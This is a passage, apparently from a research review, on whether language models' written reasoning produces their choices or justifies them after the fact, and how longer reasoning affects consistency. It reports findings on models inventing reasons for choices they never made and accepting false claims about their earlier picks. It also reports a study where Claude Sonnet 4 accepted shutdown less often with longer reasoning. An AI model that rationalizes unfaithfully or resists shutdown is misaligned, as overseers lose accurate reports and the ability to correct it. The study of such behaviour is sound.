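In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in each model's reasoning, they estimated its final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to its internal activations, by making it answer immediately, and by having a second language model look for a conclusion in the text so far. If the first two methods reveal the answer long before the third, the model is continuing to write out deliberation after its internal activity already favours one answer.

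That happened mostly on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that largely require recall. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch between how fast the probe and the text reader improved (0 means they improved at the same rate) was 0.417 there and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227. So on the hard questions, the answer became clearer inside the model as it reasoned, most plainly in DeepSeek-R1.

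Phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" also seem to reflect real shifts in the model's favoured answer, since they occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe detected a large shift. However, Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the phrase and the shift came at the same step, so the phrase may not mark when the shift happened.

### What carries over to preferences

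None of these experiments tested preferences directly. Arcuschin and colleagues asked about facts, Esakkiraja and colleagues studied tool use, and the other studies mostly used questions of common sense, logic or science. The closest task was judging social acceptability, where probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning (AUC of at least 0.993) and removing the reasoning changed at most 2% of answers. But many of those questions may have been easy; one example was whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate.

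A model probably often leans toward a choice before it writes its reasoning, especially when the choice requires no calculation. Madur found that reasoning rarely changed verdicts on moral dilemmas, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. An early leaning is less likely in close calls, where the model may have no strong preference for the reasoning to justify.

False reasons are much harder to identify for preferences than for factual claims. Anyone can check whether Messi is a basketball player, as one model claimed. In the social task, steering led a model to approve of "telling on people" because it is a form of whistleblowing that protects others. The judge marked this as a false premise, but many people would accept it in some cases. If steering made a model prefer flat B to flat A, the model could defend the change by mentioning the noise, without stating anything false.

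How convincing the reasons sound is no substitute for such a check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models pick the better of two chatbot responses, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and then, after the false claim, praised it as "focused, clear". (People did worse. Of 200 similar swaps in a test with 50 human annotators, 91% went undetected.)

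Models can even explain choices they had no earlier reason for. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. The models' later answers were spread across all ten, which suggests that they had not chosen in advance, yet their explanations supported whichever option they named. The models could report a real reason when the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it in the prompt.

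### What could replace the right answer?

One indirect test is to compare a model's stated reasons with its pattern of choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 fictional buyers with random preferences. One buyer, Macbeth, might care a lot about ceiling height when buying a flat. The researchers used new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute, and separately asked them to report those weights. The correlation between estimated and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It rose to about 0.75 for both after the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports.

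A model can act on a fairly stable preference while describing it badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same approach with Qwen3-32B. Partway through training, the preferences estimated from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones it was supposed to learn, but only at 0.25 with the ones it reported. With further training on choices alone, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

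Researchers could adapt this to a chain of thought by having a model reason in writing before choosing among many flats, estimating how much each feature affects its choices, and counting how often the reasoning mentions that feature. The features should include each flat's position in the list. If position affects the choices but never appears in the reasoning, the stated reasons leave out a cause. This would reveal a mismatch across the choices as a whole, but not why the model made any single choice.

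To test the reason a model gives for a single choice, a researcher can change the fact it cites. If the model says it picked flat A because A is closer to work, the researcher can make A farther away in the next prompt. If the model still picks A but now cites its natural light, the shorter distance wasn't necessary for the choice. But the model may have had two reasons from the start, either of them sufficient, so one test doesn't prove that it made up the first.

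Evidence from inside the model could help show whether reasoning produces a choice or justifies it. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of a model's added training weights contributed to its choices and which contributed to its reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported their preferences accurately and 0.08 in 32 that didn't. This suggests that accurate reports depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as the choices. The researchers had planted the preferences, which were simple, and the models reported them in a separate conversation. Nobody appears to have tried the method on reasons written before a choice.

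### How rationalization affects consistency

Rationalization can make a model's choices more or less consistent, depending on where its early leaning comes from. For example, a researcher might ask a model to choose between two flats twice, swapping their order the second time. If reasoning always strengthens the early leaning, it might raise the chance that the model picks the option it leans towards from 60% to 95%. The model would then be more likely to choose the same flat both times if its leaning came from the flats' features, but less likely to if the leaning came from their order.

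| Source of the early leaning | Same flat both times, 60% leaning | Same flat both times, 95% leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The model leans toward flat A in either order | 52% | 90.5% |
| The model leans toward whichever flat comes first | 48% | 9.5% |

If the leaning reflects a stable preference, a model that only justifies it will look very consistent, even if its stated reasons are wrong. If the leaning comes from the order of the options, the model will cite the short commute when A comes first and the quiet when B does. Each argument is sensible by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them. Similarly, a model might stress the chance of success under one wording and the chance of failure under another, each time supporting the answer that the wording had already suggested.

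If the reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made, that could explain why position bias grew in some small models when they reasoned, but the researchers who suggested this did not test it. They could check whether a probe can predict the choice before the reasoning starts, and whether it still predicts the same position after the options swap places. If it does, the reasoning has justified the bias when the final choice matches the prediction, and corrected it when the choice doesn't.

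Rationalization can also keep a model's choice consistent within one conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model shown its earlier answer tended to stick to it, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. In Wu's experiment, seeing their earlier reasons helped models keep their choices. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim about what it had picked 51.7% of the time when the conversation contained only its choice, and 1.5% of the time when its reasons were there too. A written reason can therefore keep later answers consistent with the first, whether or not it caused the first answer. If a researcher asks each question in a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier reason and may give a different one each time.

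## When does more reasoning add inconsistency?

Answers become less consistent when a model has to keep reasoning after it would normally stop. They are also less consistent when a model writes an unusually long chain of thought, though the length may not be the cause. Simply raising the reasoning budget usually has a small effect on consistency, and sometimes improves it. Most of this evidence comes from questions that have a right answer.

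Overthinking is reasoning for so long that answers get worse or less stable. It can happen in at least three ways. Suppose a model picks flat A over flat B nine times in ten after a short chain of thought, and the prompt mentions that a composer once lived in flat B.

- **Drift:** With longer reasoning, separate traces wander in different directions, and only six in ten end at A.
- **Irrelevant detail:** The model keeps returning to the composer, and nine traces in ten now end at B.
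- **Hardening:** The model begins a trace with a slight leaning toward one flat and ends it certain.

Drift makes a model's answers to the same prompt vary more. An irrelevant detail, such as a mention of the composer, can change the model's choice without making its answers to the same prompt any less consistent. Hardening can make each answer look firm even though the answers vary as much as before.

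### When traces drift apart

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 keep reasoning about mathematics problems. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait". On grade-school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens, about 40 times the normal length.

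Their explanation is that longer reasoning scatters the answers. They treat an answer as a number drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with its peak at the right answer r and a width of w. The average reward is then

1/√(2π(w² + σ²)) × exp(−(r − μ)² / (2(w² + σ²))).

As σ grows, the exponential part grows too, because scattered answers sometimes land near r even when the average answer is wrong. The fraction in front shrinks, because scattered answers also land away from r. The average reward is highest when w² + σ² equals the squared distance between μ and r. If that distance is less than w, any scatter lowers the average reward. With w = 1, the average reward is as follows.

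| Scatter of the answers (σ) | Average answer is 3 away from the right one | Average answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2.83 | 0.081 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

A model that is wrong on average can therefore score better just by becoming more random, up to a point. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer reasoning are largely an illusion, which seems too strong. The smallest model was already right 82.2% of the time on the grade-school problems, so there were more right answers that randomness could spoil than wrong ones it could fix, and randomly changing a wrong number rarely makes it right. More likely, the model corrected some of its mistakes.

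There is better evidence that answers vary more as reasoning gets longer. After each "Wait", the researchers sampled several answers and measured their entropy, which is 0 when they all agree. On the grade-school problems, the entropy of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. But each set of answers came from the same trace, so the entropy measures how much answers vary at the end of one trace, not how much they differ between traces. In the lever example, the answer was nearly certain by the end of each trace, and all the disagreement was between traces.

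### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured disagreement between traces more directly, usually with at least 30 answers per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

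They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

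A model can have high error-incoherence and still be consistent overall. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability p. In the squared-error version of the measure, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence on that question is p. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore scores higher than one that is right half the time (0.95 against 0.5), even though its answers vary less. To measure how much a model's choices vary, we have to look at the variance itself.

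On the science questions, both bias and variance rose with average reasoning length, but variance rose faster. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions or steps, on every kind of task. Some of this variance is not choice noise in the strict sense, because the researchers also changed the worked examples in the multiple-choice prompts between samples.

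### Separating length from difficulty

Models write more about hard questions, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each science question by median reasoning length and the attempts at each software task by median number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

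Raising the reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short traces.

The two results are compatible if the model often writes a long trace because its answer is unsettled. Suppose that in 80% of traces on a question, a model sees an easy argument, writes 500 tokens, and picks A with probability 0.9. In the other 20%, it runs into a complication, writes 2,000 tokens, and picks A with probability 0.55. The model then picks A in 90% of the shorter half of traces and 76% of the longer half. Length itself has no effect in this example, so making every trace longer would not change how often the model picks A.

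Comparing traces for the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for problems that arise in a particular trace. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to assign the length. One way is to ask the same questions under randomly chosen token budgets, compare all the answers from each budget, and record the tokens used.

A more precise test would save a trace just as the model is about to answer, then have 30 copies answer immediately and 30 others keep reasoning first. Because the copies share a beginning, any difference between the two groups would come from the added reasoning. The "Wait" experiment is close to this because each extension continues an existing trace, but the word "Wait" may suggest to the model that its answer so far is wrong. Using a neutral word instead in some copies would show how much of the variation in answers comes from that suggestion.

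### When irrelevant details gain weight

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models trivial questions padded with distractions. A prompt might say "You have an apple and an orange", then include as many as five mathematical statements or snippets of computer code, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. To vary the length of the reasoning, the researchers requested different reasoning budgets. They also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

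With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, both when the researchers set a reasoning budget and when they ranked its answers by natural length. In its longer traces, the model often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the natural length of its reasoning increased, but it showed no such pattern when the researchers set the budget. We would expect this difference if R1 wrote more when it was already confused.

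Some models resisted the distractions or even improved. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the mathematical version. On the code version, its accuracy rose with larger reasoning budgets regardless of the number of snippets, while Opus 4 dropped to about 80%. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning.

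Another task from the same paper is closer to a preference because the model must weigh several features. The model predicts a student's grade from sleep, stress, study hours and other habits. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving Opus 4 some solved examples mostly prevented this shift. Qwen3-32B's predictions, however, improved with a larger reasoning budget.

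A similar shift could occur when a model chooses a flat. If longer reasoning always led the model to give less weight to the commute and more to the composer, its choices would change but could still follow one ranking. They would become inconsistent if the shift happened in only some comparisons. Kraishan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is common, since longer reasoning did not reliably change how much irrelevant details affected a model's answers.

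### When an early guess hardens

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and several models gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers was 25 percentage points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

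With more reasoning, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. So the model was mostly guessing where it had been uncertain, and rarely replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Two other models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, mainly because they declined more often.

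The researchers see signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's traces. In one, the model first suggests that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invents supporting details and becomes "fairly sure". They also report that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Because the reasoning was more than eight times longer at high effort, the wrong answer probably appeared about three times later in tokens. But a larger share of the reasoning came after the guess, which fits the idea that further reasoning hardens a guess but doesn't prove it.

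*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a simple model of how this could work. The language model samples a first hypothesis, each later token tends to agree with it, and confidence grows with the amount of agreeing text. Whether the answer is right depends only on the first hypothesis. If 70% of first hypotheses favour flat A, then 70% of traces end at A however long they get, and nearly all traces end confidently. This pure form of hardening adds no choice noise, but someone who reads only one trace can't tell that the choice is noisy.

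The paper's own experiment does little to support its model. It compared reasoning budgets in only one language model, used 47 trick questions, and got 574 usable answers from 1,368 calls. The mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.104 on the light budget to 0.015 on the heavy one, although the paper's model predicts that it should eventually rise. The reported figures also conflict with each other. The paper says average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, but by its own definition the mismatch would then have to be above 0.25 too.

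Hardening could still make preferences less consistent if it turns "no preference" into a firm choice. A model that calls three flats equally good has not contradicted itself. But if longer reasoning leads it to pick a winner in each pair more or less at random, its picks will form a cycle about a quarter of the time.

### A collapse at the highest setting

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report another sharp drop in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. They had five models decide 100 Chinese criminal cases, eight times at each reasoning setting. A model could recommend prosecution or one of three kinds of non-prosecution: for insufficient evidence, because the law excludes liability, or because the offence was too minor to punish. They scored the answers by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a model's recommendations of one kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds, and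 macro-F1 averages this over the kinds.

On the simpler question of whether to prosecute at all, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Lowest setting | Second-highest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7686 | 0.7242 | 0.4546 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8324 | 0.8517 | 0.8451 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8118 | 0.8043 | 0.8104 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.7840 | 0.7529 | 0.7735 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.7468 | 0.7939 | 0.7915 |

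Only GPT-5.4 did far worse at its highest reasoning setting, "xhigh", than at the one below. The other models changed little or improved slightly between their top two settings. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning is not reliably better, but they don't identify what caused GPT-5.4's drop.

Missing answers may well explain the drop. A second score, micro-F1, pools all the cases and equals plain accuracy if every case gets an answer. GPT-5.4's micro-F1 fell from 0.7479 to 0.4915 on the two-way question and from 0.6493 to 0.4293 on the four-way one. Both scores fell to about 66% of their earlier value, as they would if many answers were missing for reasons unrelated to the case. Between a third and a half of the answers would have to be missing to cause this drop, depending on how the scoring treats a blank.

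Bad judgment explains the collapse to 49.15% less well than unusable answers do. Three quarters of the cases ended in non-prosecution, so a model that picked one of the four decisions at random would get the two-way question right 62.5% of the time. A model can use its whole output allowance on reasoning and leave the answer blank, or it can answer in a format that the scoring program can't read. The collapse is poor evidence of overthinking until someone counts these unusable answers.

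Zhao and colleagues found that a small reasoning budget often kept Gemini 2.5 from finishing its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy. Some apparent benefits of longer reasoning may therefore come from letting the model finish.

### Questions with no right answer

Bias, as Hägele and colleagues define it, has no meaning for a preference because there is no right answer to measure distance from. Variance still applies, since anyone can count how often repeated choices differ. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, random variation can help by bringing a wrong answer closer to the right one. Preferences can't benefit in this way, so the variation only makes them less repeatable.

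It is unclear whether longer reasoning makes preferences drift more or less than factual answers. Preferences might drift more because a model can correct a sum by checking it, but has no similar way to check whether a quiet flat is better than a short commute. But many preferences may be settled before the reasoning starts, in which case longer reasoning would change them little.

Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistency in a way that doesn't require a right answer. They asked language models open-ended questions about AI safety, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how much the lists varied. With few exceptions, answers varied more on questions that drew longer reasoning. But this compares different questions, and a contested question could cause both longer reasoning and more varied answers.

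Gema and colleagues varied the reasoning budget on questions that come close to asking for a preference. They told models that their developers had decided to unplug them, and asked whether they were okay with that. Across a set of such questions, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% or 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose this task because its trends were clear, and most of their other safety questions showed flat or noisy results.

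Sonnet 4's drop could reflect a changed preference or noisier choices, since random answers would average 50%. On one question about being disconnected, which Hägele and colleagues picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample. Reporting how often the answers to each question agreed at each budget would help show which explanation is right.

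Other evidence on preferences is mixed. In the LessWrong experiment, four models' choices between bets conflicted less with their prices for those bets at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. With reasoning on, GLM-4.5 did worse on the value ladders and two studies found more intransitive judgments of texts, but those comparisons only turned reasoning on or off and didn't vary its length.

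### Taking a majority of several traces

If separate traces disagree, a user can sample several and take the most common answer. Ghosal and colleagues compared this majority voting with forcing one long trace. With about 16,000 tokens per grade-school problem, their smallest model was 11.8 points less accurate than normal when it used them all on one trace, and 10.1 points more accurate when they were split among independent traces for majority voting.

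Voting should also make preferences more repeatable. The table assumes that the model picks its favoured option in each pair with probability 0.7. The last two columns give the chance of a cycle among three options, the first for when the favoured options follow one ranking and the second for when they form a cycle.

| Traces per question | Favoured option wins | Two separate votes agree | Cycle, one ranking | Cycle, cyclic preferences |
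|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 21% | 37% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% | 17% | 49% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 14% | 59% |

Voting reduces choice noise because reasoning traces that depart from the model's usual choice are rarely the majority. It cannot remove a structural inconsistency, because the majority preferences are themselves inconsistent and voting only reproduces them more reliably, as the last column shows.

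Hägele and colleagues found the same division, which they describe in terms of bias and variance. When they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They also point out that sampling many attempts is often impractical when a model acts in the world, since it usually can't undo one action to try another.

Taking a majority vote over several traces doesn't remove position bias either. If a model picks whichever flat comes first 70% of the time, it picks the same flat in both orders 42% of the time with one trace per order, but only 27% of the time with a vote over five. The user can cancel this bias by putting flat A first in half the traces and flat B first in the other half. The result will often be close to a tie, which reflects the model's preference more accurately than a clear majority for the first flat. Changing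 the order doesn't remove a cycle that occurs because the model changes its standard between comparisons.
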